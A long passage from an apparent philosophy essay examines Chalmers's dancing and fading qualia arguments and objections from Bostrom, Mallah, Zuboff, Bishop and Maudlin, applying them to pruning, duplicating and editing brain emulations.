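The switch also counts against the view that the isomorph has no experience at all. If that view is right, ten steps lead from vivid experience to none, and at least one of them must bring a loss large enough to notice. With a backup circuit installed at that step, flipping the switch would take the subject's experience from vivid to tepid and back without his noticing. Chalmers needs only one pair of neighboring systems whose experiences differ enough, so he doesn't have to describe how experience would dim along the series.

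The case is less clear if the flip removes experience entirely, because nobody is left to notice the loss, and when the switch goes back, the subject remembers an unbroken stretch of red. Mogensen draws this contrast when he compares possible gaps in ordinary experience with the dancing case, in which the subject is conscious throughout. To rule out a sudden blackout, Chalmers still needs his separate claim that a small replacement doesn't make experience vanish. The switching argument also doesn't refute Mogensen's own proposal about indeterminate experience, because under that proposal the subject never has a fainter experience that he could fail to notice.

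### Speed, history and attention

Chalmers concedes several gaps, including one about speed. A circuit that runs at a tenth of the brain's speed can't take over from neurons, because its signals would arrive late. Surgeons could slow the whole brain first and then use the switch, but that compares two systems at the same slow speed, so the slowing itself might have changed the colors. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to have this effect if nothing else did. The gap matters more for emulations than for people, since speed is one of the easiest things for an operator to change. But if the virtual world slows down along with the emulation, every event in the program still follows from the one before it in the same way, and it is hard to see why the slowing would turn red into blue.

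The switching argument also doesn't rule out the view that experience depends on a system's history. Someone might hold that a person born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the North sees red, and flipping a switch can't change where anyone was born. On this view, an emulation could see different colors from a brain that grew in a body solely because its past is very different. But Chalmers sees little reason to believe that the past affects present experience without leaving any trace in the system's present state, as the view requires.

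The argument also assumes that the subject is paying attention, so it doesn't rule out colors flipping at the edge of the visual field. They would presumably have to flip back whenever the subject attended to them. Organization would then determine the experiences someone attends to, and something else would help determine the rest. Chalmers rightly calls this position theoretically unsatisfying. But people attend to little of their experience at a time, and the switch gives no further reason to reject the position for unattended experiences, such as the pressure of a chair or the hum of a refrigerator.

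### Shifts too small to notice

The gap in the argument that matters most for pruning concerns small differences in experience. Chalmers imagines a dark red and a slightly darker red with nine shades between them, such that nobody can tell any shade from the next. Suppose that he sees the dark red and his isomorph sees the darker one. The eleven shades then correspond to eleven systems, from 0 to 100 percent replaced, and each replacement of a tenth moves the experience by one shade. If someone installs a backup circuit for any one of those tenths and flips the switch, the subject notices nothing. Nobody would expect him to notice so small a change, so the result isn't absurd and the argument can't exclude the inversion.

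Let *D* be the difference between the first and last experiences, counted in just noticeable differences, and let *k* be the number of steps. Together the steps must cover at least *D*, so the largest is at least *D*/*k*. If *D* is 30 and *k* is 10, some step covers at least 3 just noticeable differences and the argument applies. If *k* is still 10 but *D* is less than 10, every step could be smaller than one just noticeable difference.

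Bigger steps would narrow the gap, but Chalmers can't make them much bigger. If the switch replaced half the brain, one could reasonably say that flipping it created a new person, who would unsurprisingly notice no change. He thinks that 20 or 25 percent might be acceptable, which would still leave room for an inversion made up of four or five unnoticeable shifts. He has a better answer for color, which may depend mainly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, surgeons could replace that whole area at once, and the argument would exclude any inversion big enough to notice. He considers any remaining slight mismatch between organization and experience harmless, and thinks it would be odd for nature to allow small inversions but no large ones.

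That seems fair for a single move to new hardware, but pruning repeats the step hundreds of times. Suppose that each of 500 edits shifts the look of red by a twentieth of a just noticeable difference. If the shifts all go the same way, they add up to 25 just noticeable differences, even though each version differs from the one before by only a twentieth. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 1.1 (a twentieth of the square root of 500). The worry is therefore steady drift, which an engineer might well cause by applying the same kind of shortcut repeatedly.

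Comparing the first version with the last helps, within limits. If all 500 edits fall within one small region, switching between the original region and the fully edited one would produce the whole shift of 25 at once. An attentive subject should notice that, so the dancing qualia argument applies fully, provided the two regions still have the same organization. If the edits are spread over the entire emulation, swapping everything at once raises Chalmers's worry about creating a new person. One could instead divide the emulation into ten regions and consider switching each in turn between its original and final forms. At least one switch would then produce a shift of 2.5 or more, though a total drift of less than 10 could still go unnoticed.

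This reasoning covers only edits that preserve organization, which most pruning doesn't. The philosopher Michael Pelczar has adapted the switch to replacement circuits that are simpler inside. When organization changes, a subject who underwent the switch might notice something, and a report of a change would be worth taking seriously. The lack of a report would be much weaker evidence that nothing changed, because an engineer who keeps only edits that leave every answer the same, including the answer to "did you notice anything?", has rejected any edit that would have produced a report.

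Running the first and last versions as separate programs and asking each what red looks like wouldn't reveal an inversion either, since neither has access to the other's experience. But testing every version against the original would be an easy way to catch drift in behavior. If each test only compares a version with the previous one and allows a small mismatch, the mismatches can accumulate, just as small differences between shades do.

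### Whether missing the change is absurd

In 2010 Schwitzgebel objected that the switch is designed so that the subject can't notice it, so the failure to notice should not be surprising. In his simplified model, the introspection module gets the same signals from the silicon as it got from the neurons, so it produces the same judgment. He compares this to a brain in a vat, which can't detect a change in its surroundings if its wires keep delivering the same signals. He also mentions change blindness, in which people overlook large changes in what they see. For example, after a brief interruption in a conversation, some people fail to notice that they are talking to a different person. Schwitzgebel grants that such lapses are less severe than missing a flip of the switch, and that many of them happen because people's attention is elsewhere.

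Change blindness gives him limited support. Someone who doesn't notice that their conversation partner has been replaced could still spot the difference, because two faces send different signals to the brain. Switching between the original circuit and its replacement would go unnoticed however closely the person looked.

The module is a more serious problem for Chalmers, and his best answer to it draws on ordinary brains, whose molecules move and change all the time while their functions stay the same. Natural selection would have favored keeping those functions stable, but not details that make no difference to function. If the colors we experience depended on such details, they might be changing for everyone right now. We dismiss that idea because we assume we would notice, but anyone who accepts that introspection could miss the flip can't rely on that assumption.

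A biological theorist can reply that changing from living tissue to silicon matters, even if changing from one living arrangement to another doesn't. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line there, though the theorist will think that being alive is reason enough. Chalmers's answer works better for people who already believe that an emulation can be conscious. An operator may move an emulation between processors many times a day. If the type of processor affected the colors an emulation experiences, apples might change color for it with every move, and neither it nor anyone else would know.

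### A change of experience and an experience of change

Schwitzgebel accepts that the subject's experience changes but denies that the subject would have to notice. In *Let's Dance!*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) agree with Chalmers that it would be very implausible for someone to have dancing colors and report no change, but they deny that the switch produces such a person. They argue that a change of experience is different from an experience of change, and that Chalmers wrongly infers the second from the first.

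In van Heuveln and colleagues' version, the switch connects either the original visual cortex of a man called Bob or a silicon duplicate. They call the system CarboBob when it runs on the original and SiliBob when it runs on the duplicate. One could regard these as two people who take turns with one body, neither of whom ever sees the apple change color. Van Heuveln and colleagues offer this reading to make Chalmers's less compelling, but they advise against relying on either because people don't agree on what makes someone the same individual. Chalmers can reply that he limits the swap to about a tenth of the brain precisely to avoid the two-person reading. Few people would say that a patient with an implant that size had been replaced by someone else.

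Their argument from memory doesn't depend on counting people. To notice that the apple has turned blue, Bob must remember that it was red. They argue that the brain, instead of storing experiences, rebuilds them with some of the same visual mechanisms that originally produced them. After the flip, those mechanisms are silicon, so SiliBob both sees and remembers a blue apple and notices no change.

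They support this with a more drastic case, in which each flip instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the old one. SiliBob would be the same if CarboBob had never existed, so he presumably could not feel the difference between them. The same would hold for an engineer's emulation if someone replaced the first version with the last all at once.

Chalmers could reply that SiliBob is still badly wrong, since he misremembers how the apple looked a second ago. That error is strange, but it is about past experience, and the introspective accuracy premise concerns present experience. The dancing qualia argument would then need a further premise about short-term memory, which van Heuveln and colleagues have given some reason to doubt.

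A better reply changes the experiment so that memory plays no part. Suppose surgeons install a backup only for the circuit that handles the left half of Bob's visual field, and he is looking at a plain red wall. If the experience of each half depends on its own circuit, then after the flip the left half of the wall looks blue to him while the right half still looks red. He still judges that the wall is all one color, so he is wrong about his present experience. This answers the objection from van Heuveln and colleagues, but not Schwitzgebel's, because his module would receive the same signals about the wall as before.

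Aides raises a smaller difficulty in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*. If chance plays a part in how brains work, as Aides supposes, two equivalent circuits might drift into different states. Switching quickly between them could then produce a pattern that neither would produce alone, like a video spliced together from two slightly different takes. The subject might notice the jumble of signals, but that isn't the same as noticing that red had become blue. In an emulation, a programmer can avoid the problem by feeding both circuits the same random numbers.

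### Why Chalmers changed his ranking

In 1995 Chalmers considered dancing qualia the stronger of his two arguments, even for showing that an isomorph has any experience at all. He thought an opponent might bring himself to accept Joe, whose experience has faded, but would find it far harder to accept a subject who doesn't notice a sudden and striking change in experience. Mogensen reports that Chalmers had reversed this ranking by 2010, in his book *The Character of Consciousness*. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers likewise relies on gradual replacement to argue that an upload would be conscious, and mentions dancing qualia only as an extension to suggest that its experiences would also be the same in kind. He doesn't compare the strength of the two arguments there or explain why he changed his ranking.

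The objection from memory would be a good reason for it, whether or not it was his reason. Joe is wrong about what he is experiencing now, so how he remembers the past makes no difference. But the subject with the switch has to compare two moments, and the circuit that changes his experience may also change his memory.

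## Removing duplicate parts and cutting the brain down

An operator who worries about hardware faults may run an emulation on two computers at once. Both start from the same state and receive the same inputs, so a mismatch in their results reveals a fault. Once the hardware has proved reliable, the operator can halve the bill by switching off the spare run. Chalmers's principle implies that the remaining run still has the same experiences, because it has the same organization. But the principle concerns only what experiences are like, so it leaves open whether the two runs had two separate experiences, such as two headaches, and the operator ended one of them.

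### Two brains in the same state

Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state, there are two streams of experience, although they feel exactly alike. He calls this view Duplication. The rival view, Unification, is that both brains produce a single experience. He leaves open how many *persons* there would be.

Bostrom's main argument against Unification is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason not to make the copy. The view looks even worse if the universe is infinite, which he considers likely. Chance would then have produced every possible human brain state somewhere, so every possible pain would already exist and nobody could add to the world's pain by hurting anyone.

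He also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. Astronomers measure the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly measure 3.1 kelvin, but we can trust our reading because far more observers get an accurate one. If each exact experience existed only once, however many brains had it, misleading readings would be as common as accurate ones.

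Bostrom grants that a defender of Unification might find other ways around these results, though he expects them to be less natural. The copied pain case doesn't depend on cosmology and is probably enough to convince most people. Counting minds raises other problems, however. In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) argues that on standard functionalism, copying one person would result in three persons, or perhaps only one, and he takes this as a reason to reject the theory. Monton and Goldberg argue that a single waking brain already has infinitely many identical minds. If so, switching off a spare run would not reduce the number of minds, and Duplication would need another measure of how much experience a brain adds.

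### When a spare part is a second mind

Bostrom asks when one mind becomes two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines one built of copper wires. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise into every wire, does the same for the other components, and then pulls the halves apart, leaving two computers running the same program. Bostrom argues that one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, even though no current was crossing the middle of the wires. Until then, current could have flowed around a blockage in the upper half of a wire through the lower half. The insulation prevents this, and each half would then respond to its own inputs.

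Whether an emulation's spare parts amount to a second mind therefore depends on how they are connected. Suppose an engineer duplicates every logic gate but joins the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. A single gate does too little to have an experience, so this machine has one stream of experience, and removing the spare gates removes none of it. Bostrom says that if a duplicated stretch of computation is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, to have produced part of the experience on its own, then that part exists twice. An emulation with two separate copies of its visual areas and one copy of everything else might then have two experiences of red but only one of a headache. If two complete runs are connected only to compare their results, every experience exists twice, and switching off one run removes half of them.

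### Less than one experience

Hardware can also be unreliable. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom describes a gate that does this only 99 percent of the time. A computer made of such gates will almost always make errors, because the chance that 1,000 gate operations in a row are all correct is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000.

Bostrom considers a lucky run, in which every gate happens to do the right thing. If the gates are perfectly reliable, the computer really runs the program and the experience occurs. If the gates behave completely randomly, the computer goes through the same states only by coincidence, and there is no experience. Reliability can vary continuously between these extremes, and Bostrom finds it implausible that a tiny loss of it at some point would eliminate the whole experience. The experience also could not disappear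 piece by piece, with colors going before sounds, because every part of it depends on equally unreliable gates.

He concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly while its character stays the same. A system might have, for example, 0.85 of a stream of experience. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3, it still hurts exactly as much, but there is less of it, in the same sense that there is less pain when one subject has it than when two do.

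That comparison is hard to follow for numbers below one. With two subjects, we can point to each and say that it is in pain, but nothing similar explains what it means for 0.3 of a pain to occur. Bostrom considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether an unreliable computer runs the program, and replies that fractions could still make our concept of a mind more precise. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, distinguish intermediate counts from indeterminate ones. A count can be exactly 0.3589, which is intermediate but not indeterminate, or it can be indeterminate between zero and one without being any fraction. They argue that the processes underlying consciousness are too gradual for subjects always to come in whole numbers. In their view, our inability to imagine being 7/8 of a subject is no more evidence against such subjects than our inability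 to imagine a bat's echolocation is evidence against echolocation. This supports Bostrom's rejection of a sharp line, but it doesn't favor fractions over indeterminacy.

If Bostrom is right, an efficiency edit could reduce the quantity of experience without changing its character. Cheaper chips that make more errors might do this, and the emulation would have nothing to report. But the loss would probably be tiny on any hardware that works. If Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a mouse scales with the number of neurons, a human emulation performs about 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. For an even chance of running for one second without an error, it could average only about seven errors in 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Components that good are so nearly deterministic that the quantity of experience would be almost exactly 1. An emulation that tolerates small errors could use worse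 chips, but its simulated neurons would still have to respond reliably enough for it to keep behaving like the original person.

### What happens at the end of the series

Bostrom uses the idea of fractional experience against the fading qualia argument. If Joe sees the uniforms as brightly as the original person does but has a smaller quantity of that experience, he makes no mistake about how they look to him. Bostrom says this undermines Chalmers's argument for organizational invariance, but adds that the principle may be true for other reasons.

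Mogensen objects that Bostrom must explain what happens at the end of the series. If a fall in quantity always preserves the character of the experience, Robot still has vivid experiences, and Chalmers's conclusion stands. If the character survives only until the last step, vivid experience disappears suddenly. Chalmers argued that this could not happen, and Bostrom never defended the possibility.

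Bostrom does need to answer this, but a good answer seems to be available. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. If the quantity of vivid experience falls in proportion to the number replaced, the final replacement would reduce it from one 86-billionth of the original to zero. The quantity reaches zero without a jump, and the end of the series is not an arbitrary threshold, so Chalmers's objections to sudden disappearance don't apply. Mogensen's own handwriting analogy would support this answer.

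Bostrom's case is weaker when it moves from his examples to Joe. In the examples, the quantity of experience changes because components become unreliable or because insulation partly separates them. Neither happens in Chalmers's series, where each chip is as dependable as the neuron it replaces. Anyone who thinks quantity falls there must also assume that silicon contributes less than living tissue, which is the point in dispute. Bostrom describes how experience could fade unnoticed, but gives no reason to expect this when an engineer moves an emulation to other reliable hardware.

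### Half of an addition

Removing duplicates leaves one complete brain. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, an unpublished 2009 draft, Mallah also removes parts that have no duplicate. He was replying to Mark Bishop, who had argued that removing a conscious system's unused responses doesn't affect its consciousness. Mallah imagines removing a brain's components one at a time. After each removal, something feeds the remaining neurons exactly the signals the missing ones would have sent, so they work just as they would have in the whole brain.

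He illustrates this with a person adding 23 and 45 in her head. The whole brain works out that 3 plus 5 is 8, that there is nothing to carry, and that 2 plus 4 is 6, so the answer is 68. Suppose someone removes the components that handle the right-hand digits. The rest of the brain still works out that twenty-something plus forty-something is sixty-something, and it registers that it didn't need to carry a one because it still receives the "nothing to carry" signal. It believes it has added two two-digit numbers, even though it knows nothing about 3 plus 5.

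The rest of the brain can't notice the gap, because noticing is also a brain process. Some remaining component would have to behave differently than it does in the whole brain, for example by searching for the missing digit and failing to find it. But every remaining component receives its normal signals, so it behaves as usual. In the same way, a brain that has lost its visual system but kept the regions that form beliefs about experience will believe that it sees.

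Mallah considers it implausible that consciousness would vanish suddenly as the brain shrinks, and impossible that it would remain unchanged. So it must diminish gradually, and he thinks it becomes partial, with the person losing the right-hand digits altogether and keeping the left-hand ones as clear as before. He allows that what remains might also become "fuzzy", which the brain would be equally unable to detect. Half a brain in Mallah's sense therefore has only one column of the sum, whereas half a unit of experience in Bostrom's sense would include both.

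Mallah takes his case to show that a conscious system can be wrong about its own experience, contrary to Chalmers's premise of introspective accuracy. Chalmers could answer that his premise exempts beings whose thinking is impaired, and that a brain with no visual system is severely impaired, whatever signals it receives. This reply seems partly fair, since Joe has all his functions and the remaining brain in Mallah's case does not. But the impairment is odd, because the part that forms the false belief works normally and the only fault is that the visual system is missing.

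The argument also assumes that a part of the brain keeps its share of experience when the rest is gone. On Mogensen's holism, however, activity in one region is conscious only because it belongs to a pattern across the whole brain. A holist could say that the remaining part has a complete but smaller experience if it still forms such a pattern, and no experience if it doesn't. Consciousness might then end long before the last component is removed.

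### Zuboff's scattered brain

Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) describes a similar dissection in which all the pieces are kept. Scientists keep a dying man's brain in a nutrient bath and give him pleasant experiences by making his neurons fire in the right patterns. One night a drunken watchman splits the brain in two. The scientists consider joining the halves by wire or radio, but the signals would arrive slightly late. So they fit each half with a cartridge that supplies the impulses the other half would have sent, at the right moments.

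At each stage, a scientist named Cassander objects that the others have dropped a condition that might matter, and they always ask how the neurons could *know* the difference. With wires, the halves of the brain no longer need to be close together, and with cartridges, neither half affects the other. Soon the halves are in different laboratories, and the scientists see no need even to run them on the same day. Ten centuries later, each neuron has its own bath and attendant.

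Then one attendant realizes that if it doesn't matter where the neurons are, what makes them fire or in what order they fire, a single neuron of each type, firing once, is enough for every possible experience. Such neurons are already firing in anyone's head, so the project is pointless. And if so little physical activity provides all experience, nobody's experience is good evidence that brains exist, so the theory undermines its own evidence. Cassander must have been right that some condition was essential, though it's unclear from the story which one.

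In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) turned the story into a test for theories of consciousness. They imagine recording every neuron while a participant sees a green light and presses a button. The experimenters then force each neuron to repeat its recorded firing, next block the connections between neurons, and finally cut out the visual cortex while still playing its part of the recording into it. The participant still presses the button at every stage. According to Gidon and colleagues, integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by the possible causal interactions in a network, implies that experience ends as soon as the replay begins. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field imply that experience may change when the visual cortex is moved. Francis Crick and Christof Koch's theory, which ties consciousness to the firing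 of particular neurons, gives no reason to say that experience ends.

Suppose the components for the right-hand digits keep working in another laboratory. By Mallah's reasoning, there are now two partial minds, and neither has the whole sum. Zuboff's scientists would say that one man is still adding 23 and 45, because they assume that the pattern of firing is enough for experience, whatever causes it. Mallah and Bostrom both require the parts to respond to one another, and Bostrom adds that the response must be reliable. They therefore avoid Zuboff's absurd ending, since a neuron that fires alone on a schedule computes next to nothing.

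### Where the missing signals come from

Mallah's and Zuboff's cases assume that the right signals arrive, but an engineer would have to produce them. To see how this could work, Gidon, Aru and Larkum simulated five neurons with two input nodes in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025). Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red light switched on only one node and made one neuron fire. They recorded the neurons under green light, then showed the network red light while a simulated electrode kept each neuron's activity matched to its recording. The electrode supplied exactly the input that the silent node would have sent, and all five neurons fired.

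But the missing signals came from an earlier run of the complete network, and they fitted only its response to green light. An emulation holding a conversation would need a different recording for every course the conversation could take, and thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion courses.

An engineer could instead remove the components that add the right-hand digits and guess their output by fixing the carry signal at "nothing to carry". This gives the correct left-hand digit for 23 plus 45, but for 27 plus 45 it gives 6 instead of 7. If all digits are equally likely, the fixed signal is right 55 percent of the time. Even when the signal is right, the emulation couldn't say "sixty-eight", because the components that work out the 8 are gone.

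In practice, an engineer can remove a duplicate part without changing any answer, because its twin already supplies the signals. That leaves only Bostrom's question about quantity. A part without a twin needs a substitute that gives the right digit and the right carry for every sum, so the substitute must do at least some of the original's work. Mallah's argument doesn't show that such a substitute lacks experience, since nothing replaces the missing part in his example. It does show that reports from the rest of the emulation can't settle whether the substitute has experience, because they would be the same either way.

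## Deleting branches the program never takes

Even a part with no duplicate may do nothing for hours. While an emulation reads a contract, its code for reacting to a fire alarm sits unused in memory. If an engineer knew in advance which events would not occur, she could delete the code for responding to them, and the emulation would read the contract exactly as before. But it would lose most of its *counterfactual sensitivity*, its capacity to have responded differently if its input had been different. Chalmers counts this capacity as part of functional organization, so the deletion changes the emulation's organization without changing the outcome of any step in the run.

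*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) uses a machine that Alan Turing described in 1950. The machine has a wheel with three positions, q1, q2 and q3. The wheel clicks to the next position once a second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights when it is at q3.

| Position now | Next position, brake off | Next position, brake on | Lamp now |
|---|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | q1 | off |
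| q2 | q3 | q2 | off |
| q3 | q1 | q3 | on |

The table contains six transitions, and the brake decides which of two the wheel makes from each position. If the brake is going to stay off, three of the six go unused, and an engineer can delete them:

| Position now | Next position | Lamp now |
|---|---|---|
| q1 | q2 | off |
| q2 | q3 | off |
| q3 | q1 | on |

If she also knows that the wheel starts at q1 and passes through only seven positions, she can replace the loop with the list q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3, q1. A machine that works through this list matches Turing's wheel at every tick, but it would keep going if someone applied the brake.

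Almost anything can follow such a list. If the first, fourth and seventh of seven successive readings on a car's milometer are labelled "q1", the second and fifth "q2", and the third and sixth "q3", the milometer goes through the same sequence as the wheel, with each reading leading to the next. Hilary Putnam used labels of this kind in 1988 to argue that every ordinary physical object runs every program that takes no input. Bishop reports Chalmers's reply that a program without input has a completely uninteresting structure, which a clock and a dial would be enough to satisfy. A program that could produce a mind has branches, and nothing in the milometer corresponds to the ones the program doesn't take. Without the requirement of counterfactual sensitivity, it would therefore be hard to rule out minds in rocks under a computational theory of mind.

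### A robot looking at a red square

Bishop tries to show that counterfactual sensitivity makes no difference to experience. He imagines a robot whose program reproduces the fine-grained organization of a conscious system, so by Chalmers's principle the robot is conscious. It faces an unchanging red square and keeps reporting the color. Wherever the program could branch, the constant input sends it one way, leaving the other branches unused. Someone deletes the unused branches one by one until only a single sequence of steps remains. The robot still reports a red square and passes through the same states as before.

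If the first robot in this series experiences vivid red and the last experiences nothing, the experience must disappear at some point in the series. But each robot differs from the one before only in lacking code that the earlier one never runs. Bishop finds it implausible that code which never runs could affect what a robot sees, so he concludes that the last robot has the same experience as the first. However, the last robot only goes through a list of states, and a rock can do the same if its states are labelled suitably, so rocks would have the experience too. Bishop takes this to refute functionalism, because it implies that far too many things have minds.

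Bishop presents the argument as a variation on fading qualia, but it rests on a different premise. Chalmers can allow that replacing a neuron changes experience slightly, but Bishop needs the stronger claim that deleting an unused branch doesn't change experience at all. Given that claim, the long series of deletions is hardly necessary, since the same reasoning would apply to deleting every unused branch at once.

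The step from the clockwork robot to the rock is also open to doubt. Bishop treats them alike because the same computation can run on any hardware. But the robot's states would occur in the same order whether or not anyone labeled them, and they still drive its voice, whereas the rock matches the list only because someone chose the labels to fit. Someone who requires a system's organization to belong to the system itself could accept that the robot sees red and deny that the rock does.

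### What the robot believes

Chalmers answers that the deletions would gradually destroy the robot's beliefs. Believing that a square is red involves being ready to say "no" if asked whether it is green, and to notice if it turns green. A robot with a single line of steps can respond only to what actually happens. It produces the sentence "I see a red square" without judging that it sees one. If experience fades along with belief, no robot in the series is badly wrong about its own experience, so the introspective accuracy premise gives no reason to think experience survives.

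Bishop anticipated a version of this reply. He imagines damage that cuts the link between the robot's camera and the memory that holds its picture, so that the memory contains a red square whatever is in front of the camera. The robot no longer responds to the scene. But its program is intact and reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same, like a person's hallucination of red. Bishop concludes that a lack of sensitivity to input does not in itself impair experience.

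Chalmers accepts that such a robot could be conscious, because the sensitivity he cares about is in its cognitive processes, which the damage doesn't affect. If the stored picture changed, the program would still respond to the change. He compares an ordinary human, a blind human, and a humanoid preprogrammed to go through one specific series of brain states. He finds it most plausible that both humans are conscious and the humanoid isn't.

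Mallah objects that the reply about beliefs depends on which parts of the robot change first. In his version of the series, someone replaces components with dummies that step through a fixed sequence of states whatever signals reach them. If dummies replace the visual areas first, the regions that form beliefs about experience still receive their usual signals and could still respond to different ones. So the robot really believes that it sees vivid red. If the experience depends on counterfactual sensitivity in the visual areas, that belief is false, and the robot is in the same position as Joe at the basketball game.

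Chalmers could reply, as he could about Mallah's shrinking brain, that his premise doesn't cover a robot this impaired. But the impairment would have no effect until the square moved. Or he could accept that the robot still sees red while the script fits, but that would mean counterfactual sensitivity in the visual areas isn't necessary for seeing red. Mallah instead regards the dummies as equivalent to missing parts, so he thinks the robot's consciousness becomes partial without the robot noticing.

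Mallah also argues that opponents of functionalism can borrow Chalmers's reply by saying that replacing neurons with silicon gradually destroys beliefs. Joe would then have no false beliefs about his faded experience, and the fading qualia argument would have no force. This goes too far, because deleting branches changes what a robot would say and do in other circumstances, which is our main evidence of what anyone believes, while replacing a neuron with an equivalent chip doesn't. The opponent has to claim that Joe is losing his beliefs about the uniforms even though he would answer every possible question about them just as the original person would. Mallah says dualists already think that a functional duplicate without experience has no beliefs. But Chalmers is a dualist, and in answering the philosopher Katalin Balog he argues that such a duplicate's claim to be conscious would be false,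 which it could hardly be if the claim had no content.

Chalmers concedes that it may be hard to see how mere counterfactual sensitivity could affect consciousness, but adds that it's hard to see how *any* physical property could. Still, there is some reason to think that brain activity matters, because stimulating an active part of a brain can change what a person reports. No comparable evidence could show that unused responses matter, since removing them can't change any report.

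### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already designed a machine that makes the role of unused responses look strange. He begins with an ordinary computer called Klara and supposes that running its program on certain data produces a toothache. Klara is made of clockwork, and its memory is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 if full and a 0 if empty. Maudlin then asks what the laziest machine that could run the same program on the same data would be.

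He first rearranges the troughs in the order in which Klara visits them, so that she only ever moves to the right. If she visits a trough twice, he puts a second trough at the later place and connects the two with a pipe, so that they fill and empty together. He then replaces Klara with an arm that slides along the row and fills, empties or leaves alone each trough exactly as she would have. What the arm does never depends on what the troughs contain, so no one who thinks that minds depend on computation would say that it computes enough to have a toothache.

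Maudlin restores the missing responses with spare copies of Klara. At each trough he installs a float, set at the water level that the original data would produce, and chains it to a block of wood. The block jams the gears of a copy of Klara, which is set to the state Klara would have reached at that point. If the water level is different, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over from the arm. Maudlin calls the apparatus Olympia. It responds correctly to any data, so it runs Klara's program. But with the original data no float moves, so none of the copies run.

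Three claims now conflict:

- Any machine that runs the right program on the right data has the toothache.
- A machine that performs only a trivial computation doesn't have it.
- What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

By the first claim, Olympia has a toothache. But the only activity is the arm moving and perhaps the floats unlatching. By the second claim, the arm alone has no toothache, and by the third, adding motionless machinery can't give it one. Maudlin keeps the third claim and concludes that running a program is never sufficient for consciousness.

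Someone might reply that connecting the copies changes the activity, because different data would then have led to different results. Maudlin answers that removing pins that a pinball never comes near doesn't change its path or the reasons for it, although a harder push would now have had a different result. He also shows that small changes would stop Olympia from responding to different data. A thin piece of metal could hang between the gears of each copy, without touching them, and jam them if the wooden block came out. Or the chains could slowly rust until any pull would break them. On the computational view, the toothache would end once the chains became too weak, even though nothing ever pulls on them.

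Suppose an operator resets an emulation every morning and gives it the same inputs, perhaps for a demonstration. To save money, she could build something like Olympia. She would record everything the emulation does on the first day and then play the recording back, while a small program compares each incoming signal with the original. If a signal differed, the machine would load the full emulation in the right state and continue from there. According to Maudlin's first claim, the emulation would have its experiences again on every day that the signals all matched, as long as the disk holding the full program was connected. If a technician unplugged the disk on such a day, the experiences would stop, even though the machine carried on exactly as before.

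Barnes replied in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that a machine computes only if its input actively causes what it does, and that Olympia doesn't meet this condition. When the troughs contain the expected data, the water in them doesn't make the arm do anything. Hardcastle defended the computational view differently in *Conscious Computations*, arguing that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

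Chalmers's principle doesn't imply that Olympia has a toothache either. Klara's gears push one another, and Olympia's moving arm has no parts that correspond to them. The two machines share an organization only if each is described so coarsely that it counts as a single part passing through a series of states. So a defender of Chalmers can deny that Olympia has a toothache, and can also deny that the recording with the emulation on standby has one.

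But the extra pieces of metal raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because someone could place one among gears inside Klara that happen not to turn during the run. Maudlin gives a similar example in which researchers record every neuron in someone's brain on two occasions and find exactly the same firing. Between the recordings, the person has lost one connection, which played no part in the activity on either occasion. The researchers would surely infer that the two experiences were the same, but a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time.

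Maudlin leaves open that a brain of silicon, or even of water pipes, could be conscious if its parts acted on one another in the right pattern. But he warns computationalists that they can't dismiss his intuition about the idle blocks and keep the intuition behind gradual replacement. People accept silicon neurons because it seems not to matter what carries the signals, as long as the pattern of activity stays the same. If an untouched piece of metal can end a toothache, they have little reason to be confident that switching to silicon can't end one too.

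### Dispositions and actual causes

Chrisley (2006), in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, defends the view that Bishop and Maudlin attack. He argues that counterfactual differences are physical. A fragile glass differs from a tough one before anyone drops either, because its material is different. In the same way, two programs that would respond differently must differ in some actual property, such as the contents of a memory chip. He adds that Bishop's argument proves too much. If facts about what would have happened couldn't explain anything, computational states couldn't explain anything either, not even why a calculator shows 68 after someone adds 23 and 45.

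This answers the complaint that counterfactual sensitivity is unphysical, but it doesn't answer Maudlin, whose pins are physical parts of the pinball table and still have no effect on the ball. To answer him, Chrisley needs a reason why a difference in idle parts should affect what someone experiences now. He draws on a theory that ties perception to expectations about how sensations would change with movement. Seeing a solid cube, for example, may partly consist in being ready for what would come into view if one leaned left. Chrisley understands such an expectation as a disposition to produce the state that goes with the new sensation. If he is right, deleting the code for leaning left could change how the cube looks to an emulation that sits still, and scientists who searched for the basis of experience only among currently active processes would miss part of it.

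Under his proposal, unused branches contribute something only if idle structure alone carries the expectations. If the brain actively predicts what it would see from the left, those predictions are part of the run, and deleting only the branches that never run will leave them in place.

Gary Bartlett thinks computational theories of experience face a dilemma. If they don't require a system to be sensitive to input, a rock can count as running any program. But if they do, experience seems to depend on machinery that does nothing. One possible way out is to let a system count as running a program on only some inputs, so that it wouldn't need idle machinery for the rest, but Bartlett argues that this doesn't rescue the theories.

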